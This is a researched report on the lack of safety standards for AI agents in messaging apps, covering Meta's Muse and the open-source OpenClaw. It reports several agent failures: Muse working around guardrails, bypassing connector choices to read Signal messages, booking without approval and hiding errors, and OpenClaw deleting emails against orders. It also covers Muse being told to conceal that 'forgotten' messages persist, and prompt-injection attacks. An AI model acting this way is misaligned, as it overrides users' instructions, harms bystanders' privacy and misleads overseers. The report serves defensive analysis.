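# The lack of shared safety standards for AI agents in consumer messaging apps

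## AI agents in messaging apps and the kinds of safety standard

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and can take actions for a person as well as answer questions. For example, it may send messages, buy things, book appointments or delete files. In 2026 people can reach AI agents through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and other apps they already use to talk to family and friends. A messaging agent is an AI agent that people use through such an app, or that reads and sends messages there for them. Companies offer messaging agents to the public without a shared safety standard, meaning published requirements that the maker or an outsider could check the product against, and each company decides for itself when its agent is safe enough to release.

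*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that "AI agent" has no settled definition. It uses the term to describe, as a working definition, a system that pursues goals for a user with outside tools. A tool here is any function that the model can call, such as a calendar look-up, a web browser or a "send" button.

### From chatbot to agent

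Suppose Ana messages Ben on WhatsApp to ask whether they can move Thursday's dinner from seven to eight. Ben could paste her message into a first-generation chatbot, which *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as producing a fluent answer in a single pass and stopping there. He gets a polite draft, but he still has to check his calendar, change the restaurant booking and send the reply himself. If the draft is bad, he throws it away.

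An agent with access to Ben's messages, his calendar and a booking site can act on a message as well as answer it. When Ana writes, the model reads her message along with Ben's standing instructions and calls the calendar tool to check Thursday evening. The software runs the look-up and returns the result, which shows that Ben is free at eight. The model then calls the booking site, reads the confirmation, and calls the messaging tool to tell Ana that eight is fine. Ben may not find out about any of this until Ana thanks him. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in general terms: in each round the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and the tool's result feeds into the next round.

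A mistake anywhere in the loop now has effects outside the chat window. Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical office agent that can list calendar events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the agent emails the user's colleagues a notice that includes details of the medical appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool worked. The user approved the new time but never saw the wording of the email.

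Unlike Ben, Ana did not choose the agent, yet it reads what she writes and answers her in his name. She is a bystander, a person who never agreed to use an agent but whose messages or data it handles.

### Encryption, and why an agent usually falls outside it

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipients' devices can unscramble it, and the company that carries the message cannot read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, calls it the best protection available for conversations. WhatsApp applies it to all personal chats, including group chats. Telegram offers it in "Secret Chats" but, as the technology site Android Authority notes, does not turn it on by default for ordinary direct messages.

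An agent has to read a message to act on it, and most agents run on a company's servers. When someone writes to such an agent, the company's server is one of the two ends of the conversation, so the company receives the message even if the encryption works perfectly. WhatsApp says that its parent company, Meta, receives whatever people send to Meta AI, the assistant built into the app, whether in a direct chat or from within a group, and that personal messages not sent to the assistant stay encrypted. In *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages*, Knodel and Fábrega (2025) asked whether anyone can resolve the tension between the privacy that users expect from encrypted apps and the data that AI features need.

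Meta has responded with Private Processing, a technology that WhatsApp says lets Meta AI summarise unread messages on machines where neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read them. Stuff (2026) reported that in May 2026 WhatsApp announced an "Incognito Chat" with Meta AI, which uses the same technology and has disappearing messages. These features narrow the exception for some uses, but they also replace a guarantee based on keys that users hold with one based on how a company has built its servers, which ordinary users cannot inspect.

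### Three routes into a messaging app

An AI agent can work with a messaging app in three ways, and which one it uses determines who can read the messages and who can switch the agent off.

The shortest route for an agent into a messaging app is through the company that runs the app. Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026, and people can message it in WhatsApp as they would a friend. Muse runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud for each user and reaches email and other services through connectors, which are authorised links that the user sets up. Meta (2026) promised for later in the year a version that encrypts the whole virtual computer with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access the contents of the ordinary version. Users can disconnect a service at any time and can refuse an action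 when Muse asks for approval, which Meta says it does before sending an email or making a purchase. A second program on the same machine has to approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. Meta designed all these controls itself, and because it both makes the agent and owns the app, no separate party decides whether the agent can reach the public.

A third-party agent, made by someone other than the platform, connects through an interface that the platform provides for outside software. On WhatsApp this is the Business Platform. Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* says it lets a company's software send messages, make and receive calls, and manage groups. A customer's message is encrypted until it reaches Meta's Cloud API, the server that acts for the business. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* explains that Meta then decrypts the message, forwards it to the business, and may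 keep it for up to 30 days. Both Meta and the business can therefore handle the message as readable text, although Meta commits to using it only on the business's instructions. The customer can stop writing, the business can shut down its agent, and Meta can close the connection. There is now a dispute over who may have such a connection.

Telegram goes further and lets a bot, its word for an automated account, act from inside a person's own account. In Secretary Mode, the bot receives messages sent to the account owner and, if the owner allows it, answers them in the owner's name. The owner grants separate rights to reply, to mark messages as read and to delete them. According to Telegram's *Connected business bots*, the owner also chooses which chats the bot handles, including whether it handles chats with people outside the contact list, and can pause it in one chat or disconnect it. Under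 its *Standard Bot Privacy Policy*, Telegram can remove a bot in response to abuse. The bystander who is messaging the owner has none of these controls. Telegram attaches a data field to each of the bot's messages identifying the bot as the sender, but this is a weaker safeguard than a notice shown to the person reading.

In a group, a Telegram bot by default receives only commands and replies meant for it, plus service messages such as notices that someone has joined. If the group makes the bot an administrator, it receives everything anyone writes.

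The third route bypasses the messaging company. An agent on a phone or computer can read an app's contents if the operating system gives it access to notifications or to the accessibility functions that let software read the screen aloud for blind users. In November 2026, Reuters journalists tested this with Muse and Signal, a messaging app known for its encryption. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the tests do not show Muse breaking Signal's encryption. Messages have to be decrypted for the recipient to read them, and an agent with the right permission can then read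 them too.

On this route, the agent's maker may receive the text if it is processed on a server rather than on the device, and users often cannot tell which happens. EFF examined the assistants that Google and Apple build into phones and found that Apple clearly says its notification summaries stay on the device. It found nothing in Google's documentation on what happens to notifications that a user lets Gemini read. The device owner can stop such an agent by revoking the permission, if they know it exists. The operating system's maker can close the route for everyone, and Apple restricted the one on the Mac, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Reuters report. Signal can do little about either. EFF wants every device to have a setting that lets users bar AI from a particular app. It has also called for common standards that would require users to opt in before any such system could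 read their encrypted conversations.

Muse appears on both the first and third routes, so a standard that covered only what an agent does inside WhatsApp would leave out what Muse reads elsewhere on the phone.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. Prompt injection exploits this. It is text from outside, such as a message or a web page, that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. For example, a stranger might send Ben a note saying that his parcel will come on Tuesday and that any assistant reading the note should end its next message with a pineapple emoji. If Ben then asks his agent to summarise his unread messages, it should tell him about the parcel and might also mention the strange request, but an agent fooled by the note would add the emoji to its summary.

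An attacker can hide harmful instructions in text that an agent reads. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender with hidden text that directs the user's agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This attack works only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders control, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta".

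A messaging agent has all three almost by definition. The inbox is private, sending messages is part of the job, and on WhatsApp anyone with a person's number can message them. The agent reads incoming messages, so an attacker can reach it by sending one and does not need to lure it to a malicious website. In a group, any member can do the same.

One remedy is to remove one of the three. Meta based a design rule for its developers, the "Agents Rule of Two", on this idea. For email, the Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an agent process only mail from trusted senders, or write only to approved recipients. The Telegram setting that excludes strangers' chats does something similar for messages. However, an agent that ignores unknown numbers will also miss messages from a plumber or a new landlord. The filter can also miss attacks, because a friend may unknowingly forward a text that contains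 malicious instructions.

### What people mean by a standard

The word "standard" can mean several things, and a company can truthfully claim to meet one kind of standard while its agent remains unsafe. One kind is a technical protocol, which specifies how two pieces of software exchange data. The best-known protocol for agents is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* describes it as a standard for connecting AI applications to other software, such as an assistant to a note-taking app. MCP makes connectors easier to build and includes controls that let users limit an agent's access. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that the protocol does not guarantee the security of those controls, which depends on how carefully developers implement them. An agent can use MCP correctly and still forward a user's inbox to a stranger.

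A management-system standard covers how an organisation is run. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, requires a company to assess its risks, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. Meta has an ISO 27001 report for the Cloud API and a SOC 2 report, which is an auditor's opinion on a service company's internal controls. Both relate to how Meta runs the service that carries the messages, but neither tests whether an agent that a business has connected to it will follow malicious instructions in a message.

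Product safety standards test the product itself, not how its manufacturer is managed. A motorcycle helmet standard, for example, requires a laboratory to drop a helmet onto an anvil and measure the shock to a dummy head inside. It specifies the drop height, the anvil's shape and the highest reading allowed. For AI agents, this kind of standard is the least developed. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June 2026 that many agent security issues lacked standardised benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing, in which testers play the attacker. It added that developers also needed standard tests of how reliable agents are when not under attack.

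In certification, an outside body checks products or companies against a standard and issues a certificate to those that meet it. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which is any procedure, by the maker or an outside tester, for showing that a product meets a standard. A certificate is only as useful as the standard it is based on, and it covers only what the assessor examined. EFF warns consumers that the certificates AI companies display can be informative about their business services but do not always apply to the version sold to the public.

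Platform rules and laws are binding, whereas standards generally are not. Platform rules are the contract terms and technical limits that a platform sets for agents on its app. The platform can change them and chooses which risks to leave to others. In its *Terms of Service for Bots*, for instance, Telegram disclaims all responsibility for payments that people make through bots and sends any dispute to the payment provider or the bot's developer. Laws bind everyone they cover, including platforms, and courts or regulators enforce them. Laws tend to use general words, such as "appropriate" security or a "safe" product, so engineers need a standard that defines those words in measurable terms.

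### The pass threshold

Besides a test, a safety standard needs a pass threshold, the measured level at which a product counts as safe enough, such as the highest permitted reading for the helmet. For an agent, someone would first have to decide what to measure, and the usual measures of quality are a poor guide to safety. Zhang and colleagues describe how evaluation has moved from the quality of an answer to whether the system reaches the task's intended end state. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment could score well on that measure because it moved the meeting and notified everyone.

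The threshold would have to specify how often the agent may fail and under how much attack. If each injected message has a 1 percent chance of fooling an agent, and the tries are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred messages has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Rare failures also add up without an attacker when many people use an agent. If an agent does something harmful once in a million tasks, and ten million people use it once a day, it does harm about ten times a day.

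Doshi and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that even an unlikely failure may be unacceptable when an agent handles customer data or medical records. They would use software outside the model to block certain data flows, and they accept that this makes the agent less autonomous and less useful. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends hard limits but doubts that these alone can balance security and usefulness well, so it would add filters that catch attacks most of the time. Under the first approach, a tester checks that a forbidden action cannot happen, while under the second the tester measures how often it happens, and whoever writes the standard has to set and justify an acceptable rate. A workable standard for messaging agents might well use both, for example by requiring that an agent can never send one person's private messages to a stranger but tolerating a certain rate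 of errors in restaurant bookings.

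## Meta's Muse and the failures its own staff reported

Meta had no shared pass threshold to meet, so it chose its own for Muse. In April 2026 it delayed the release to make the agent more secure. When Muse launched in the United States on 8 September, Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the extra work had let the company "cross the threshold" and "hit the minimum bar we needed to". He added that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake. In her report, Paul did not give a figure for that bar or name any outside body that checked whether Muse had reached it.

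### The launch

Adults can use Muse for free or pay $20 or $100 a month for heavier use. It can send email, book travel and sell a car, and Meta designed it to connect to a person's calendar, payments, shopping, health apps and smart home. Because it runs in Meta's cloud, it can keep working on a task after the user closes the app. It can also start conversations. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Many of the failures that Meta's staff later reported began with an unsolicited message from Muse.

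People can write to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Paul and Ortutay, 2026) describes WhatsApp as a place to message the agent and does not report that this lets Muse read a user's other WhatsApp chats. Muse is therefore another contact in WhatsApp, and it searches inboxes and fills in booking forms on the user's virtual computer in the cloud. Meta's engineering account, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), lists the iOS app, the Android app and the web page as the clients that connect directly to that computer. WhatsApp is not on the list, so messages from there presumably pass through WhatsApp's own servers first.

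In early October, TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that Muse had 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads. By mid-November, downloads had passed 10 million. Meta has said that about a quarter of account holders return each day. If most of those downloads led to accounts, roughly two million people use Muse daily, so even a rare fault can affect many of them. On 7 December, Meta extended Muse to the European Union, announcing the move in *Meet Muse* (2026).

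Meta's employees tested Muse before its public release, and Reuters saw some of their internal posts from the week of the launch. One employee asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it worked around its guardrails and exposed the employee's private iCloud photos. Another asked it to watch for tickets and other things that sell out fast. Muse stopped reloading the page after about 15 minutes, passed over other errors without telling the employee, and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no obvious reason. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, complained that he kept having to log back in. Others were delighted, including an employee who called Muse "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia.

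Meta did not respond to Paul's questions about these posts. It released the agent the same week, so either the minimum bar allowed such faults, or Meta thought they were rare enough to accept, or the posts came too late to affect the decision. A published threshold would let outsiders tell which explanation is right.

### Meta's protections, layer by layer

Sheasha, a software engineer and vice president at Meta, assumes that any agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta trained the model to recognize prompt injection, but its engineers did not rely on that training and tried to limit the damage a hijacked agent could do.

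Suppose a user asks Muse to sort out a late parcel, and an email about the parcel contains a hidden instruction to send the user's tax records to a stranger. Several layers of protection would have to fail before the stranger received the records.

Each user's virtual computer, or virtual machine, is a software imitation of a real one. Many can run on the same physical server without access to one another's data. The machine holds the user's files, a web browser and the login details for connected services. This layer guards against leaks between users, so even if the parcel email took complete control of one person's Muse, it should gain no access to anyone else's. However, Muse does send some data out of the machine for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (technical reports that show engineers how the software is performing). Keeping the virtual machines apart does not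 protect that data once it has left.

Within the virtual machine, Meta confines the agent to a "runtime cell", a Linux container that acts as a walled-off area with its own file system. The cell contains the user's working files, the program that runs the agent and the agent's tools. The safety software runs on the same machine but outside the cell, to stop a hijacked agent, or a malicious program it has downloaded, from switching it off. The agent can have full administrator rights inside the cell, but those rights give it no special power over the surrounding system. Meta also withholds the Linux privileges that a program would need to inspect other running programs or reconfigure the network. Sheasha calls the result "two isolated security domains on one box".

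Muse does not see real passwords, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). It works with surrogate tokens, which are stand-in codes, while the real credentials stay in encrypted storage. If the parcel email told Muse to reveal the user's email password, the attacker would get only the stand-in. The account itself is less well protected, because an agent that can already read mail through a connector can search for tax records without the password.

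Outside the cell, a service called hatch-safety ("Hatch" was Meta's internal name for Muse) inspects the language model's inputs and outputs. It uses classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "probably a prompt injection". Ideally, one of them would flag the parcel email before Muse acted on it. Meta also uses this layer against the dangers of very capable models, which Sheasha calls frontier risk. Filters like these catch only some attacks.

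If the classifiers miss the email and Muse tries to send the records, the request goes to Sentinel, the second program that has to approve Muse's contact with the outside world and one that Muse cannot override. As Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* explains, Sentinel can allow a request, block it or refer it to the user. A user can let Muse read from a service without letting it write there, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Sentinel is meant to stop private data from leaving and to stop the agent from doing things its user has not authorised. Muse needs private data and has to read what strangers write, so Meta can tightly control only the third condition in the lethal trifecta, which is what the agent sends out.

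Sentinel works only as well as the rules about when to ask the user for approval. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has authorised before. Meta has to decide which actions are sensitive, including whether giving a buyer the user's home address is a routine part of selling a chair or needs fresh approval. Each company currently makes these decisions for its own agent.

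Finally, Meta pays outsiders to find flaws that its own testers have missed. It first ran this bug bounty privately with selected security researchers, then opened it to everyone on launch day. The programme pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. These sums give skilled people a reason to attack the system and report the flaws they find. Bounty reports can show that particular attacks work, but not how often Muse fails in ordinary use. Meta also decides which reports are valid.

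Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and that Meta expects the safety systems to make them much rarer and less damaging. This prediction includes no limit on their frequency or severity that anyone could hold the company to.

### What employees reported in November

In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, published ten weeks after the launch, Paul (2026) described more than two dozen internal posts about actions Muse took against users' wishes. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds the agent. The posts are good evidence of what can go wrong but weak evidence of how often it does, because people post in such a group when something has failed, and the number of employees who used Muse without trouble is unknown.

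Some employees received messages that seemed meant for somebody else. Muse wrote to them about a childcare request they had not made, career advice they had not sought and orders they had not placed. One man mostly used Muse for tides and fishing weather. In early November, it added to his usual update that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him another person's details. Constantin also reports another post, in which an employee described Muse offering to message a seller about a coffee table in what the employee called "not my conversation".

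Muse might be mixing up accounts, which would be a serious breach of the isolation that Meta advertises, or it might be making the messages up. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave the feedback group the second explanation in early November. He wrote that Meta had built in prompts that push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that the model appeared to respond to them with hallucinations. He added that these tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security. Some users got updates on Bitcoin balances.

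Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, also told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was passing on real data or inventing it. In a Fortune article, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, Ma (2026) describes the out-of-context messages as confirmed hallucinations but does not say who confirmed this.

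The hallucination account is plausible. It explains why the messages arrived unprompted, and a balance exact to the cent is weak evidence against it, since a language model can invent a precise figure as easily as a round one. But Roberts spoke of "many" of the messages, not all, and Meta holds the records needed to check. An independent tester could learn more by putting a distinctive, fictitious bank balance in one Muse account and checking whether it ever appeared in another.

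The fault matters even if every balance was fictional, because a person who believes a false balance may overspend, and one who believes that Muse leaks bank details may waste a day changing passwords. Meta appears to have caused the problem by instructing the agent to start conversations when it had nothing to report.

### Actions nobody asked for

Other posts concerned actions rather than messages. According to Constantin, one employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. By Meta's description of the system, Muse should ask before taking a step like a purchase. The public account does not show whether Muse failed to ask, treated an earlier instruction as approval, or had the employee's agreement without the employee realising it.

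Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports a case from outside the company. Matt Robb, a user of Meta's social network Threads, had Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. According to screenshots he posted, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup, and he did not realise that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating. Here too, it remained unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation it already had.

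If Robb had authorised Muse to sell the item, every step it took was an ordinary part of a sale. He may well have approved each step in general and still have wanted to know that a stranger would be at his door. Permission to "sell this" does not specify whether the agent can disclose an address, and the person who grants it has probably not thought about the question. The buyer was also at risk, because they relied on an agreement with software and travelled, or planned to travel, to the home of someone who was not expecting them.

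Muse can also make phone calls for some users, in a test version that Meta expanded in September. *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Meta had tried routing some tasks through a "human concierge", a contractor who makes the call, and that one contractor had reportedly behaved in a racist way. When a contractor makes the call, another person learns about the user's errand, and whoever answers the phone may not know that an AI agent started it.

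Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service hold them responsible for the agent's actions. Under those terms, the customer pays for an unwanted Airbnb booking, although a court might not enforce them. The terms also weaken one incentive for Meta to make Muse ask for approval more often, because Meta does not automatically pay when Muse fails to ask.

Responding to the November report, Roberts called Reuters' examples "isolated incidents" and said that Meta tests extensively and keeps improving its protections. A spokesperson told Ma that employees have access to different versions of Muse from the public, and that internal testing is meant to find such problems. This is a fair point about some of the posts, since careful testing of a new agent will probably turn up faults. But Robb was a member of the public, and Reuters reproduced another of the employees'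 complaints with help from outside Meta.

### The Signal tests

Muse, installed on an employee's personal phone, reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she posted. She was sure she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked. A colleague replied that Muse had also surprised him with messages about apps he had not connected. He had then discovered that it had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

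Reuters described her post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. Muse fetched messages from Signal on Android and on a Mac when the testers told it to. Both times it bypassed Meta's connector tool, where users choose which services to link, and relied on permissions from its initial set-up.

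On Android, the route was through notifications. When a message arrives, Signal decrypts it on the phone and passes a preview to the operating system to display. Android lets the owner give an app access to all notifications, for example so that a smartwatch can repeat the phone's alerts. An app with that permission also receives Signal's previews.

On the Mac, Muse combined accessibility access with permission to take screenshots. Accessibility access can let software read the text in each window and press buttons, because some aids for people with disabilities need to do both. Software with both permissions can open a conversation and read it much as a person at the computer would.

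The same requests failed on an iPhone, which gave Meta's agent different powers. This suggests that the operating system's rules determined the outcome. Bot Mutiny cautions that the iPhone result applies to the testers' set-up and may not hold on every version.

These tests show that Muse could read Signal messages when asked. The employee complained that it had done so without being asked, and the evidence for that is her post and her colleague's similar experience. The tests make both accounts more credible because they show that Muse was able to access the messages. They also weaken the argument that the problem was limited to special versions for staff. Paul reports that the results indicated the problem was continuing and could affect other people.

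Meta responded that users had consented. Roberts said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. A spokesperson told Ma that Android users have to opt in to notification access, which is a general Android feature. On a Mac, users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta's account conflicts with the employee's claim that notification access was on by default. The difference between the staff and public versions might explain this, or the employee might have accepted the permission during set-up and forgotten it.

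Even if Meta is right that everyone clicked "allow", users could confirm twice without learning which conversations Muse would read, which is what they care about, because the operating system's prompts cover only technical powers such as recording the screen. The user agreed to let Muse see notifications, and these happened to include her sister's private messages. Someone checking what Muse could read would naturally look at the list of connected services, which would not include Signal. Meta could have closed much of this gap by having Muse ignore notifications from any app the user had not connected.

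The sister had even less say. She had chosen an app known for its privacy and had never agreed to anything Meta offered. She could not have found the permission on someone else's phone or switched it off.

### The dispute over Mac messages

A columnist for Inc. magazine made a more serious accusation in September. According to AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026), the columnist alleged that Muse took old and new conversations from Apple's Messages app on a Mac and uploaded them to Meta's cloud, even though the user had explicitly told it not to. Meta says Muse accesses other apps only with permission, which contradicts the columnist's account.

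The Signal tests make it believable that Muse could read private chats on a Mac, since accessibility and screenshot permissions apply to Messages as much as to Signal. But they do not settle the dispute, because the testers asked Muse to read the messages, while the columnist said that it had ignored a refusal. Narrower permissions might fix an agent that interprets its permissions broadly, but one that disregards a direct instruction needs a control that works even when it disobeys.

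In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data. The update restricted the accessibility route and added permissions specifically for agents, according to Bot Mutiny. KBY Technologies' *Signal Blocks OS AI Agents; macOS 27.3 Full Disk Access Changes* (2026) adds that a test version of macOS 27.3 makes it harder to grant Full Disk Access, which lets an app read files across the computer.

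On 20 November, Signal began blocking screenshots by default so that phones' operating systems could not feed users' messages to Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'*). It had taken similar steps against Microsoft the year before. The block would not have prevented what the testers saw Muse do. On Android, Muse used notifications and did not need screenshots, and KBY Technologies reports that Signal says it cannot apply the same block on a Mac.

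Other companies have shut agents out. Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has said that the bank will not let agents act on customer accounts. Companies have no agreed way to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, so a blanket ban is the cautious choice, even though it also excludes any agent that might deserve access.

### The files Muse keeps on other people

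Apart from these failures, TIME found that Meta designed Muse to keep a dossier on each user and on the people in that user's life. Its reporter analysed Muse's internal instructions, which users can find in files on their own virtual machines. Every hour, Muse revises the dossier using the chats, messages and emails it has read. The dossier covers how people met, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays similar findings by WIRED.

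Meta told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to people, "including information about others that you choose to share", in order to be helpful. The spokesperson did not dispute the findings. Meta's argument is roughly that a good human assistant would also remember that a user's brother is not speaking to an aunt. But if five of the brother's relatives use Muse, Meta may have five pages about him on its servers, even though he has shared nothing with the company. He has no way of knowing about those pages or correcting them.

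Users can export the files, and Meta says they can always tell Muse to "forget" something. But this does not necessarily delete the original message, and according to TIME, Meta's instructions to the agent include a line that begins, "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". A user who asks Muse to forget an illness might reasonably think the information has been deleted.

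Meta says that nobody else's agent can enter a user's virtual machine, but the instructions describe agents on many machines that "teach each other through shared lessons", such as when a nudge is most likely to work. Muse is supposed to remove names and other identifying details first. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one machine to another. Even if the machines are isolated in this way, something learned from one person's conversations can influence how Muse treats others. Users' privacy then depends on how well Muse, which by Meta's own account sometimes invents bank balances, removes identifying details.

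TIME's evidence is mainly instructions, so it shows what Meta told Muse to do more clearly than what Muse did in each case. Meta chose to let users browse these instructions. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said the company wanted people to be able to explore the system's internals. Few developers are this open, although TIME doubts that most users know the files exist.

On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading an investigation by several US states into Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that his office has demanded documents on how Meta uses Muse users' data, the pages about people in those users' lives, use by minors, and the quality of age checks. Meta has 30 days to reply. The investigators will consider whether Meta broke consumer protection law by failing to keep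 Muse safe and secure, although no published standard defines "safe" for an agent.

### Which protections applied to which failures

Meta has not published technical findings on most of these incidents, so this report partly relies on Meta's description of the design to infer which protections relate to each one.

| Failure | Closest protection | How far it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Private iCloud photos exposed | Guardrails on what Muse may access | Muse worked around them |
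| Ticket monitoring stopped | None of the security layers | They do not test reliability |
| Bank balances and chats that seemed to be other people's | Separate virtual machines | Should prevent leaks between machines, but cannot prevent invention |
| Airbnb stay booked without permission | Approval through Sentinel | Failed, if the employee's account is right |
| Seller's address given to a buyer | Approval through Sentinel | Unclear whether an earlier permission covered it |
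| Signal messages read on Android and Mac | The user's choice of connectors | Muse bypassed it by using device permissions |
| Pages about people who do not use Muse | The user's power to make Muse forget | Gives the people described no control |

Meta built its strongest protections around the virtual machine in the cloud, but in the Signal case the messages came in through apps on a phone and a laptop. Sentinel can stop Muse from forwarding a Signal message to a stranger, but Muse has already read the message by then. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has cited the isolated machines and users' control over connections when dismissing calls for industry-wide safety standards. The Signal tests showed that users' control over connections can be bypassed.

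The false bank balances fall outside the design for a different reason. Sentinel checks whether Muse may perform an action, and Muse is allowed to message its own user. Neither isolation nor hidden passwords can ensure that the message is true. Fixing the problem meant changing the prompts or the model, and users are relying on Meta's statement that it has done so.

The failures that employees described arose when people used Muse for toys in photographs, fishing weather and holiday bookings, with no attacker involved. They are therefore little evidence of how well the runtime cell, the hidden credentials or the classifiers would withstand a determined prompt injection, the threat that most of the architecture addresses. Mathrubhumi reports that in tests before the launch, prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails. Meta may have fixed these weaknesses in the months before September,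 but no public test result shows that it did.

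## An experiment with agents on a Discord server

Most of what outsiders know about Muse comes from employees' posts and Meta's account of its design. Researchers have studied OpenClaw, a free agent that people install themselves, much more closely. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave on Discord, a group-chat app, and then published the conversations. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes agents that obeyed strangers, handed over private emails and mistook an impostor for their owner, as well as attacks that the agents resisted.

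### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can read, change and run its code. Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group that ran the experiment, says in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that the agents run on a computer and talk to people through WhatsApp, Discord, Telegram, iMessage and other apps.

The owner runs a program called a gateway on a home computer or a rented server. It connects the owner's messaging accounts to a language model the owner chooses and to a set of tools. When a message arrives, the gateway passes it to the model along with text files that hold the agent's personality, its standing instructions and facts about the owner. The model then replies or calls a tool, for example to run a command or send an email. The agent can edit these files, including its own instructions, so one conversation can change how it behaves in the next. It can also act without receiving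 a message. By default, the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and the owner can schedule other jobs.

All this requires wide access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists login details, local files and third-party plugins among the things an OpenClaw agent needs. The paper also reports that by May 2026, five months after the first code appeared, more than 360,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there. A star is a bookmark, so this does not show how many people run the software. OpenClaw added its own iPhone and Android apps in June, according to *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* (Hale, 2026).

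Meta chose a minimum safety standard for Muse, even if it did not publish it. With OpenClaw, each owner chooses the model, the permissions and who may message the agent. Two OpenClaw users may therefore run agents with very different risks, and a laboratory that tested one agent would learn little about the other.

### The deleted emails

OpenClaw's best-known accident involved only an agent and its own user. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. On 23 February 2026, she posted on X that it had started deleting her emails anyway and that she could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it "like I was defusing a bomb".

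Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger and filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenClaw compressed the session to make room, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference that it had deleted the entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. All three are based on what Yue posted.

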